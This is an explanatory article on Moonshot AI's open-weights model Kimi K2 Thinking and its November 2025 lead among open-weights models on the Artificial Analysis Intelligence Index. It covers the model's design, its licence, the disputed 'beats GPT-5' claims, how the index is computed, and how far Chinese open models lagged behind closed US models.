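# Kimi K2 Thinking's November 2025 lead among open-weights models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

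## What is Kimi K2 Thinking, and what did it achieve in November 2025?

Kimi K2 Thinking is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. It is an open-weights model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it on their own hardware. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns input into output. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and let people use the models only through a service run by the developer or a partner.

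The day after the release, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published its measurements of the model. The firm gives language models the same ten tests and combines each model's results into one number, the Intelligence Index. K2 Thinking scored 67 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K2-Thinking*, 2025), the highest score that any open-weights model had reached. The next-best open-weights models scored 61, and among closed models only GPT-5 scored higher than K2 Thinking.

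### The ranking of 7 November 2025

GPT-5 scored 68 at its "high" reasoning setting. That score and those of the other closed models below come from Artificial Analysis' *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025), and the open-weights scores come from the firm's report of 7 November. All the scores are from version 3.0 of the index. The firm has rebuilt the index several times since, and scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

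| Model | Developer | Access | Intelligence Index v3.0, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | OpenAI | closed | 68 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | open weights | 67 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | closed | 65 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (thinking) | Anthropic | closed | 63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | open weights | 61 |
| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | open weights | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | closed | 60 |
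| Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 | Alibaba | open weights | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | open weights | 57 |

GPT-5 Codex, OpenAI's variant for programming, also appears at 68 in DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, so K2 Thinking was third if one counts variants of the same model separately. (The article attaches these numbers to the firm's narrower Agentic Index. They match the Intelligence Index, and on the Agentic Index Artificial Analysis placed K2 Thinking second.)

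Who held the open-weights lead before Moonshot is less clear than the November report suggests. In that report, Artificial Analysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had led for most of the past year and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b "briefly took back the leadership position" for the United States in August. OpenAI published that model on 5 August, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). But in Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025), dated 6 August, it scored 58, behind DeepSeek R1 0528 at 59 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B at 64. By November, gpt-oss-120b stood at 61 and the same Qwen model at 57. Published weights don't change, so the scores moved because the measurement changed, and the American lead seems to result from the revised index at least as much as from the August release.

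gpt-oss-120b may no longer have led the open-weights models when Moonshot released K2 Thinking. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) called MiniMax-M2's score a new all-time high for open weights and described the continued leadership of Chinese laboratories, which it traced back to DeepSeek's releases of late 2024. MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b both round to 61, so K2 Thinking either took the lead back for China or widened a lead that MiniMax had regained by a fraction of a point eleven days earlier. The margin is six points in either case. K2 Thinking's lead lasted through at least one rebuilding of the index, since the chart of open-weights leaders in Artificial Analysis' *2025 Year End State of AI Highlights Report*, which uses version 4.0, includes K2 Thinking, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

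### The company and the model

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot AI in March 2023. The company uses the name Kimi for both its chatbot and its models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and that it raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation above $20 billion. In November 2025, Moonshot was much less well known outside China than DeepSeek.

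K2 Thinking is a reworking of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025 and updated that September. Both have about a trillion parameters, which made them among the largest open-weights models of their time. Both are mixtures of experts, a design that makes this size practical. A language model handles text as tokens, units that are often parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. An ordinary "dense" network uses every parameter to compute every token. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token.

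NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) specifies a network of 61 layers, one of them dense. Each of the other 60 has 384 experts, of which the router selects 8 per token, plus one shared expert that handles every token. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. Multiplying 44 million by 384 and then by 60 gives 1.01 trillion parameters, which is nearly the whole model. The nine experts that process a token in each layer total about 24 billion parameters across the 60 layers, and the other parts of the network that are always active bring the total to the 32 billion that Moonshot gives as active. Each token therefore takes about as much computation as it would in a dense model of 32 billion parameters, but the machine has to hold all the experts in memory because the next token may need any of them.

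Moonshot added reasoning to Kimi K2 after July. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which Artificial Analysis loosely estimates takes roughly ten times as many tokens per query. Moonshot kept the architecture and parameter count the same and changed the post-training, the stage in which a developer tunes a model already trained on a large body of text. *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, a DeepLearning.AI article on MiniMax-M2, lists the earlier Kimi K2 at 50 on the index, seventeen points below its reasoning successor. Artificial Analysis took the release as further evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, was driving such gains, though Moonshot has not published its methods in detail.

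Moonshot trained the model to combine this reasoning with tools such as a search engine, a web browser and a program that runs code. K2 Thinking reasons, calls a tool, reads the result, reasons again about what to do next, and repeats, whereas many earlier systems reasoned once and then acted. In Moonshot's example, it solved a doctoral-level mathematics problem in 23 such rounds, and the company says it can make up to 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls without human help. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was not much surprised. In *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, he noted that closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4 already made that many calls, that Claude was known for thinking between calls, and that MiniMax-M2 had just brought this ability to open-weights models.

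The context window also limits what "hundreds of steps" can mean. The model can attend to at most 256,000 tokens at once, but in the search tests Moonshot allowed up to 300 steps of up to 24,000 reasoning tokens each, so a long task can overflow the window many times. According to the footnotes to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot hid all earlier tool outputs whenever the window filled up, so on its longest tasks the model works from its own notes rather than the pages it found.

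The last change was to the format of the weights. Moonshot had published the earlier K2 with 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, or about a terabyte for a trillion parameters. It published K2 Thinking with most weights as 4-bit integers (INT4), which can take only sixteen values. At half a byte each, a trillion parameters would take about 500 gigabytes. The actual files total about 594 gigabytes because the integers need scaling factors stored beside them and Moonshot compressed only the experts.

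Rounding weights to 4-bit integers after training usually damages a reasoning model, because small errors can build up over thousands of tokens. Moonshot therefore used quantization-aware training during post-training. The computation simulates 4-bit arithmetic while the corrections are applied to full-precision weights, so the network learns weights that still work after rounding. The company reports that this roughly doubled generation speed, and it ran all its published tests on the compressed version, which is the one people download. Artificial Analysis suggested that Moonshot chose integers over the rival 4-bit floating-point format because Nvidia chips older than Blackwell do not support the latter.

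The smaller files let more people run the model, though doing so on desktop computers was still expensive. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, relays a report from the developer Awni Hannun, who ran it on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, at about 15 tokens a second.

### Open weights, not open source

Moonshot calls K2 Thinking "open-source", and much of the press has repeated the term. Moonshot has published the weights but not the training data, and it has released only parts of the training code, such as its custom optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2* entry assesses openness against fourteen criteria, including documented data sources, full training code and a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Outsiders can run K2 Thinking, study its behaviour and train it further on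 their own data, but they cannot rebuild it or look up what data it was trained on.

The licence also falls slightly short of open source. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) adds one clause to the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, alter and sell software on almost no conditions. If a commercial product or service built on the model has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, it must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface. Use above these thresholds is still free, although some summaries, including DeepLearning.AI's, wrongly say that it isn't. Willison called the result "not quite open source", and Lambert found it reasonable but not "truly open source". OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the unmodified Apache 2.0 licence, though it too kept its training data private.

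### Where "beats GPT-5" came from

K2 Thinking did not beat GPT-5 on the Intelligence Index. Reports that it had beaten GPT-5 were based mainly on test results that Moonshot published with the release. The announcement led with three tests, and Moonshot's figures put K2 Thinking ahead of GPT-5 on two of them. It scored 44.9% to GPT-5's 41.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of thousands of expert-level questions on which Moonshot let the model use tools, and 60.2% to 54.9% on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs faults in real software, K2 Thinking scored 71.3%, behind GPT-5 at 74.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%.

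VentureBeat's launch-day article said that K2 Thinking had caught up with GPT-5 in "key third-party performance benchmarks". Third parties had written the tests, but Moonshot ran K2 Thinking through them. The article listed five of the model's scores and said it was consistently ahead of GPT-5 on them, although GPT-5 scored higher on both of the listed coding tests in Moonshot's chart. The article also swapped the two models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-5 led by 85.7 to 84.5. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* was more careful, reporting that the model led on some tests but not others.

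Moonshot's full comparison supports The Decoder's account. NVIDIA reproduces the comparison in 26 rows, but its figures for LiveCodeBench and Terminal-Bench differ from those Moonshot published. In the other 24 rows, K2 Thinking scores higher than GPT-5 in ten, ties in one and scores lower in thirteen. K2 Thinking leads on most of the web-search tests and several of the coding tests, while GPT-5 leads on most of the mathematics and general knowledge tests.

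K2 Thinking's most quoted result is its score on Humanity's Last Exam. The model cannot read images, so Moonshot used only the text questions and ran GPT-5 on the same subset, where GPT-5 scored 41.7%. This was a fairer comparison than using OpenAI's own figure of 35.2% for the full set, which would have made K2 Thinking's lead look wider. Moonshot also blocked K2 Thinking's access to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets where answers to the exam might be found. With the site unblocked, its score rose to 51.3%.

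Without tools, GPT-5 led K2 Thinking instead, by 26.3% to 23.9% in Moonshot's table and by 26.5% to 22.3% when Artificial Analysis ran the exam itself. In Moonshot's table, tools added 21 points to K2 Thinking's score and about 15 to GPT-5's. These results suggest that K2 Thinking had somewhat less knowledge than GPT-5 but was better at looking things up, at least with the tools and step limits that Moonshot chose.

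In independent testing by Artificial Analysis, K2 Thinking scored 93% on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent. This was the highest score the firm had recorded for any model, open or closed, and the nearest rivals scored 87%. In the firm's coding tests, K2 Thinking ranked first or joint first among open-weights models but did not rank first overall in any of them.

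### The $4.6 million figure

Coverage of the release put the cost of training the model at $4.6 million. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* and The Decoder both credit the figure to CNBC. In the passage that Willison quotes, CNBC attributed it to one unnamed source "familiar with the matter" and said it could not verify the number.

It is also unclear what the reported cost covers. CNBC's sentence is about K2 Thinking, while The Decoder's paraphrase refers to the cost of training "the Kimi K2 model". If the figure covers only the reasoning stage, the cost of training the trillion-parameter base model is extra. If it covers everything, K2 Thinking cost about $1 million less than DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, which was already famous for its low cost. The quoted passage gives neither the number of chip-hours nor the price per hour, so readers cannot recalculate the total.

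*Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) reports that Yang Zhilin, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, called the figure "not an official number" and said the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it. He neither confirmed nor denied the amount, but the price of a single training run would omit the trial runs and abandoned ideas that came before it. It would normally also leave out salaries and the purchase of the chips (the Kimi team said that it trains on Nvidia H800s). The $4.6 million is therefore at best the cost of one run, while the billions that American laboratories raise and spend cover a whole company's budget.

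## How does the Intelligence Index turn many tests into one score?

In November 2025 the Intelligence Index was a plain average of a model's percentage scores on ten tests. Kimi K2 Thinking's score of 67 therefore depends on which tests Artificial Analysis chose, how it ran and marked them, and how much each one counted.

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron founded Artificial Analysis, which publishes its main rankings for free. The firm's *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025) advertises subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter, custom benchmarking, and "AI Launch Support", which supplies performance figures and independent validation for product launches. It lists leading AI laboratories among the firm's subscribers, so the firm ranks some of its own customers. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* discloses that its founder, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, has invested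 in the firm. There is no sign that these ties affected K2 Thinking's score, but "independent" here means only that the firm is separate from the model's developer, and it still has commercial ties to the industry.

### The ten tests of version 3.0

Version 3.0 applied from 2 September to December 2025. The task counts below come mostly from Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* and *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describe retired tests in their latest form, so some may differ slightly from those of November 2025. For example, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a technical report on a South Korean model, gives 47 tasks for Terminal-Bench Hard under Artificial Analysis' definition, but the firm cut the set to 44 in January 2026.

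GPT-5's scores come from *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (Radhakrishna, Tiwari, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow that reprints Artificial Analysis's results on each test for about thirty models. The last column shows how much the index rises if a model solves one more task.

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | GPT-5 (high) | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
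| MMLU-Pro | answer ten-option questions in 14 subjects | 12,000 | 87.1% | 0.001 |
| GPQA Diamond | answer four-option graduate science questions | 198 | 85.4% | 0.05 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answer expert-level questions without tools | 2,158 | 26.5% | 0.005 |
| LiveCodeBench | write programs for coding-competition problems | – | 84.6% | – |
| SciCode | write code for steps of laboratory research problems | 288 | 42.9% | 0.03 |
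| AIME 2025 | solve problems from a US mathematics competition | 30, ten times each | 94.3% | 0.33 |
| IFBench | follow exact instructions on counting and format | 294, five times each | 73.1% | 0.03 |
| AA-LCR | answer questions about 100,000 tokens of documents | 100 | 75.6% | 0.10 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | finish computing jobs by typing commands | 47, three times each | 30.5% | 0.21 |
| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | help a simulated customer with phone problems | 114, three times each | 84.8% | 0.09 |

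### From answers to percentages

Artificial Analysis prompts every model "zero-shot", meaning the prompt includes the task and the answer format but no worked examples. The firm's current rules set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next token, at 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. Ordinary models may write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while reasoning models may write as many as their developers allow, which suits K2 Thinking because it uses many tokens.

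The usual measure is pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the total number of attempts, and each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Repeats reduce the effect of luck without giving the model extra chances. A model that solves an AIME problem in seven runs out of ten earns 0.7 of a mark for it.

Marking differs from test to test. In the multiple-choice tests, a script extracts the chosen letter. Automatic checks run the submitted code, and a Terminal-Bench Hard task fails if any check fails. In 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B plays the customer, and the score depends on the final outcome, such as whether the customer's mobile data works. For Humanity's Last Exam and AA-LCR, a second language model judges whether an answer means the same as the official one. A script checks AIME answers first, with a language model as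 backup.

These choices can change a score a lot. When Radhakrishna and colleagues ran the ten tests on ServiceNow's own Apriel model, they used a different judge model on two tests, no judge on AIME and a shorter time limit on Terminal-Bench Hard. They got 57.8% on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, compared with Artificial Analysis's 68.4%, and 26.3% on AA-LCR, compared with 20%. The differences partly cancelled out, and the averages came to 50 and 52.

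### From percentages to one score

The index is a weighted sum:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

Each s is a test score and each w is that test's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The firm's version history says that version 3.0 changed the weights but doesn't list them. The ServiceNow table makes it possible to work them out. GPT-5's ten scores add up to 684.8, so their plain average is 68.48, and the table gives its index as 68.47. The same sum comes within 0.01 of the listed index for Grok 4 and for the earlier Kimi K2. Each test therefore counted for one tenth. (The paper also describes the index as normalising for difficulty and variance between tests, but a plain average leaves no room for that.)

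Each test has a weight of one tenth, so a gap between two models on one test changes the gap between their index scores by a tenth as much. K2 Thinking scored 93% on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom and GPT-5 Codex scored 87%, which gave K2 Thinking a 0.6-point advantage on the index from that test. On Humanity's Last Exam, K2 Thinking scored 22.3% and GPT-5 scored 26.5%, which put K2 Thinking at a 0.42-point disadvantage.

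GPT-5 at its "high" setting had scored only 84.8% on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, a set of 114 simulated calls about phone problems, so the test gave K2 Thinking an advantage of about 0.8 index points over that model. Without it, GPT-5 would average 66.7 on the other nine tests and K2 Thinking between 63.5 and 64.7, depending on how its 67 was rounded. GPT-5's lead would then be two to three points, compared with one to two on all ten tests.

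𝜏²-Bench Telecom also determined which open-weights model led in early autumn. In the ServiceNow table, gpt-oss-120b has an index of 57.98, just ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus at 57.71 and Qwen3 235B at 57.47. Without that test, DeepSeek leads with 60.0, followed by Qwen at 57.9 and gpt-oss-120b at 57.1. The American lead in open weights that the firm reported for that quarter therefore depended on one of the index's ten tests.

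𝜏²-Bench Telecom has this much influence because equal weights don't give tests equal influence on the ranking. Across the ten closed-model entries in the table, MMLU-Pro scores run only from 80.6% to 88%, so the test can separate two of those models by at most 0.7 index points. Scores on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom run from 31.6% to 84.8%, which is worth up to 5.3.

### What a one-point difference means

Solving one more Terminal-Bench Hard task adds about 0.2 points to the index, and solving one more AIME problem adds 0.33.

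Artificial Analysis estimates a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the index, based on more than ten repeat runs of certain models, according to VentureBeat's report on version 4.0. If that means about one point either way and also held for version 3.0, the gap between two models would be uncertain by up to about 1.4 points, because the squares of independent errors add. K2 Thinking was one to two points behind GPT-5, which is too close to rank the two firmly, but its six-point lead over the next open-weights models is well outside this margin.

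Repeating the same tasks also doesn't show how much a score depends on which tasks are in the test. If the 47 tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard are a random sample of the hard command-line jobs someone might have chosen, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, or 1.3 points on the index. The margin on a comparison between models is probably smaller, since every model gets the same tasks, but it isn't zero.

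Scores have also changed within a single version of the index. The ServiceNow table, from about the end of September, lists gpt-oss-120b at 58. On 7 November Artificial Analysis gave it 61, under the same version number and with the same published weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet similarly went from 61 to 63. A rerun, a correction or a change of hosting service could explain these changes. A three-point shift is larger than the gap between K2 Thinking and GPT-5, so comparing scores requires knowing their dates as well as their versions.

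### What the score leaves out

The index score does not depend on how much a model writes to reach its answers. K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens on the ten tests, the most the firm had recorded for any model and about twice as many as GPT-5. The average was about 77 million for reasoning models and 14 million for other models.

Users pay for those tokens and wait for them. Moonshot's standard service charged $2.50 per million output tokens, which accounts for nearly all of the $356 that the full set of tests cost to run, though a chart caption in the same report gives $380. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* lists the cost as $913 for GPT-5 and $41 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. But the standard service produced only about 8 tokens a second, so an answer of 10,000 tokens would take about 21 minutes. Moonshot's "turbo" service ran at about 50 tokens a second but raised the cost of the tests to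 $1,172, more than GPT-5 and second only to Grok 4. Other companies could also host the model, and several had already begun to, so users were not limited to Moonshot's prices and speeds.

How long a model reasons also affects its score. GPT-5 scored 68 at its "high" reasoning setting and 43 at "minimal", so each score applies to a model at one setting.

K2 Thinking accepts only text, but this did not lower its score, because version 3.0 tested only text. The average also doesn't show that the model was weaker at programming. It came second on LiveCodeBench, sixth on Terminal-Bench Hard and seventh on SciCode. Its second place on the firm's Agentic Index can hide this too, because that index averaged Terminal-Bench Hard and 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, and the model's 93% on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom made up for its sixth place on Terminal-Bench Hard.

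### Why scores from different versions cannot be compared

Artificial Analysis replaced version 3.0 in January 2026, after three of its tests had become saturated, meaning that the best models got nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguished between them. GPT-5.2, for instance, scored 96.9% on AIME 2025, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Version 4.0 replaced AIME, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench with GDPval-AA, which has models produce office documents and other professional work; AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers to factual questions; and CritPt, a set of unpublished physics research problems on which the best model scored under 12%.

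The top score fell from 73 to 51, though no model had become worse. If K2 Thinking's old score of 67 were put in the new table, the model would appear to beat GPT-5.2, then the leader, by 16 points.

The other seven tests went over the following months:

- In June 2026, version 4.1 dropped IFBench and replaced Terminal-Bench Hard and 𝜏²-Bench Telecom with harder successors that, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), separate the leading models better. K2 Thinking's best test was among those that went.
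- In September, version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as saturated.
- In October, version 5.0 dropped SciCode, AA-LCR and the original Humanity's Last Exam.

Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine tests and includes none of the original ten unchanged. The tests most like those in version 3.0 are HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

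Scores can differ widely even between neighbouring versions of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1 in August 2026 and 51 on version 4.3 in September.

A change of tests affects each model differently, so subtracting a constant doesn't make scores from different versions comparable. Qwen3 235B's score fell about seven points from version 2.2 to version 3.0, while gpt-oss-120b's didn't fall. A sound comparison needs scores for both models on the same version, and these often don't exist for older models. Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher who keeps a gallery of model designs, found on 2 November 2026 that only 15 of the gallery's 87 models with an Artificial Analysis page had a version 5.0 score.

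### Is a single number worth having?

Artificial Analysis says that its index has limits and may not suit every use, but that no other metric gives a more useful overall comparison of language models. A good practical reason to use it is that developers choose which results to announce, as Moonshot did, while Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same tests under the same rules. Raschka uses the index as a broad check on new releases and warns that a difference in score can't show which design choice caused it.

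The firm has responded most visibly to the objection that tests saturate, a problem that extends well beyond this index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, and that leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year. Replacing tests keeps the index informative about new models but interrupts its record of scores over time.

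Contamination is harder to detect. The questions in version 3.0's tests were public, so a model might have seen them, or their answers, in its training data. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models, including K2 Thinking, on newly generated variants of AIME problems. Every model scored lower on variants of the 2025 problems than on the originals, by 7.1 points on average. On variants of the 2024 problems, which had been public for longer, the average drop was 14.2 points. Partial memorisation of the originals would produce this pattern, though the variants may also have been somewhat harder. Inflating one test score by seven points raises a model's index by about 0.7, and distorts the ranking only if some models benefit more than others. K2 Thinking's results in the study were too erratic to show whether it did. It scored 59.6% on a set of past AIME problems where the other 15 models averaged 91.8%.

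The firm has since moved towards questions that developers can't see. In version 5.0.1, the tests it labels as having private data carry half the total weight.

There is no obvious reason to weight office work, programming and physics equally, or in any other proportion. In version 3.0, three of the ten tests covered coding, which gave programming three times the weight of competition mathematics. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, studied how much such choices matter, using developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks. They ranked models by version 3.0's ten tests, then checked how well this ranking predicted the order of models on tests they had held back. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, a simple average of the standardised scores reached 0.82. Adding the rest of the benchmarks raised this only to 0.83, which could be chance. With a statistical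 model that allows for each test's difficulty, the improvement was clearer, from 0.80 to 0.84, and equal weights predicted as well as a scheme that gave similar tests less weight.

This suggests that a plain average of ten tests is a fairly good guide to which models are broadly stronger. It is less useful for separating near-ties. When Lin and Lin included some benchmarks more than once, models moved about two places on average under equal weights and 0.6 of a place under Lin and Lin's own scheme.

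## How far behind closed US models were Chinese open models?

At its release, K2 Thinking was between three and eight months behind the best closed American models, depending on the measurement. The shortest figure comes from version 3.0 of the Intelligence Index, on which GPT-5 was the only closed model to score above 67. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three months before K2 Thinking came out. K2 Thinking was further behind on most other measurements, and on one of them it did not clearly lead the other open-weights models.

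### Gaps, lags and what they compare

A gap is the difference in score between two models on the same day. A lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weights model matching it. The two can move in opposite directions, because a five-month lag means a larger gap when closed models are improving quickly. The lag is shortest on the day an open-weights model comes out, and it grows until a better one appears.

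Comparing open with closed models has mostly meant comparing Chinese models with American ones. The leading closed models are American, and the ten highest-scoring open-weights models in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), dated 30 April, all came from Chinese laboratories. Exceptions include gpt-oss-120b, which is American and open, and Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offers only as a service.

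Rankings also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. Taking these into account, Nathan Lambert guessed in Interconnects that the gap in "raw performance" was "4-6+ months". He thought that Chinese laboratories release models much sooner after building them than American laboratories do, and that Anthropic sometimes holds a model for months. If he was right, K2 Thinking made Moonshot look closer to the frontier than it was, because the rankings compared Moonshot's newest work with its rivals' older work. Lambert also wondered whether unreleased models matter, since nobody outside the laboratories can use them.

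### K2 Thinking on other tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the standards agency NIST, tested K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks in November 2025 and published the results in December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release and an advance on earlier open-weights models, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, released in August. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

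| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | cybersecurity | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench | cybersecurity | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repair | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU | knowledge in several languages | 87.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 77.7 |
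| GPQA | graduate science | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 91.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 |

On a plain average of the eight, K2 Thinking is 8.7 points behind GPT-5, 4.3 ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 and 7.1 ahead of gpt-oss. "Modest" fairly describes the average improvement on DeepSeek, but not the 14-point gain on CVE-Bench. On Cybench, K2 Thinking showed no gain over DeepSeek and scored below gpt-oss.

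CAISI also tested Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released five and a half months before K2 Thinking. Opus 4 did better on all three cybersecurity and software tests, while K2 Thinking did better on GPQA and both mathematics tests. So how far behind Chinese open models were depends a great deal on the subject.

The research group Epoch AI combines tests differently. It fits a statistical model to results from many benchmarks to estimate a single capability score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models don't all have to be run on the same tests, and each score has a confidence interval. In the table published with Epoch's May 2026 analysis, K2 Thinking scores 145.6 (interval 142.4 to 152.1) and GPT-5 scores 150.0 (interval 146.4 to 157.6).

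The table also makes it possible to work out a lag:

lag = release date of the open-weights model − release date of the first closed model with at least the same score

The first closed models to match or exceed K2 Thinking's score of 145.6 were OpenAI's o3 (147.3) and o4-mini (146.9), both released on 16 April 2025, 204 days (6.7 months) before K2 Thinking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March, scored slightly lower, at 145.1, and counting it as a match would lengthen the lag to 7.4 months. The true lag could also be much shorter, since the intervals for K2 Thinking and GPT-5 overlap.

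K2 Thinking has no clear lead over other open-weights models in this table. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from July 2025, scores 145.8, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September, scores 145.2. The intervals are about ten points wide, so the three models are indistinguishable here. On the Intelligence Index, K2 Thinking was ten points ahead of the other two.

The longest lag comes from the research organisation METR, which estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For K2 Thinking, the estimate was just under an hour, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

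### Why the measures disagree

The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. In November 2025, the Intelligence Index included 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, K2 Thinking's best result, but had no cybersecurity test. Two of CAISI's eight benchmarks were on cybersecurity, and they account for about 70% of K2 Thinking's total deficit to GPT-5. On the other six, K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by an average of 3.5 points.

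A tester's set-up also affects how models score on the same benchmark questions. On SWE-bench Verified, K2 Thinking scored 15 points lower in CAISI's set-up than in Moonshot's, and GPT-5 scored 12 points lower, so the gap between them grew from 3.6 points to 6.8. A developer has good reason to find the tools and prompts that suit its own model. An outside tester usually has less time for this and may use settings that suit a competitor better.

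Token budgets probably had a similar effect. Because K2 Thinking writes so much, a tight limit on tokens, steps or time would probably lower its score more than GPT-5's.

The lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. One way to measure it is to set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and count the months between the first closed model and the first open-weights model to pass each one. As of spring 2026, about 110 such comparisons put open-weights models roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine benchmarks with public questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on eight with private questions. From mid-2024 onwards, the results are almost the same for Chinese open-weights models alone.

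Epoch AI also notes that open-weights models tend to do worse on private tests, and suggests that their developers may work harder at raising public scores. If so, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is. But private tests may overstate it somewhat. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to retain data, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI has also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the supposedly private tests, and that access could raise closed models' scores. Neither public nor private tests correct for the release delays that Lambert described.

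### After November 2025

K2 Thinking was this close to the top for less than two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, made little difference on the ECI, scoring 149.7. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scored 153.5, nearly eight points above K2 Thinking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, scored 149.9. On the Intelligence Index, the best closed score had risen to 73 by the time Artificial Analysis retired version 3.0 in January, widening the gap from one point to six.

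The date K2 Thinking lost the lead among open-weights models is less certain. When version 4.0 of the index launched, GLM-4.7, from the Beijing company Z.ai, led those models with a score of 42, nine points behind GPT-5.2. Z.ai had released GLM-4.7 on 22 December, so K2 Thinking's lead may have lasted less than seven weeks. Going by Artificial Analysis' year-end chart, it lasted nearly twelve weeks, until Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026.

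Moonshot's later models show that the time lag can shrink while the score gap grows. The table uses Epoch's scores from May 2026, and each lag is calculated as it was for K2 Thinking.

| Model | Released | ECI | Best closed model that day | Gap in points | First closed model at its level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 145.6 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.2 | 4.6 | o3 | 6.7 |
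| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
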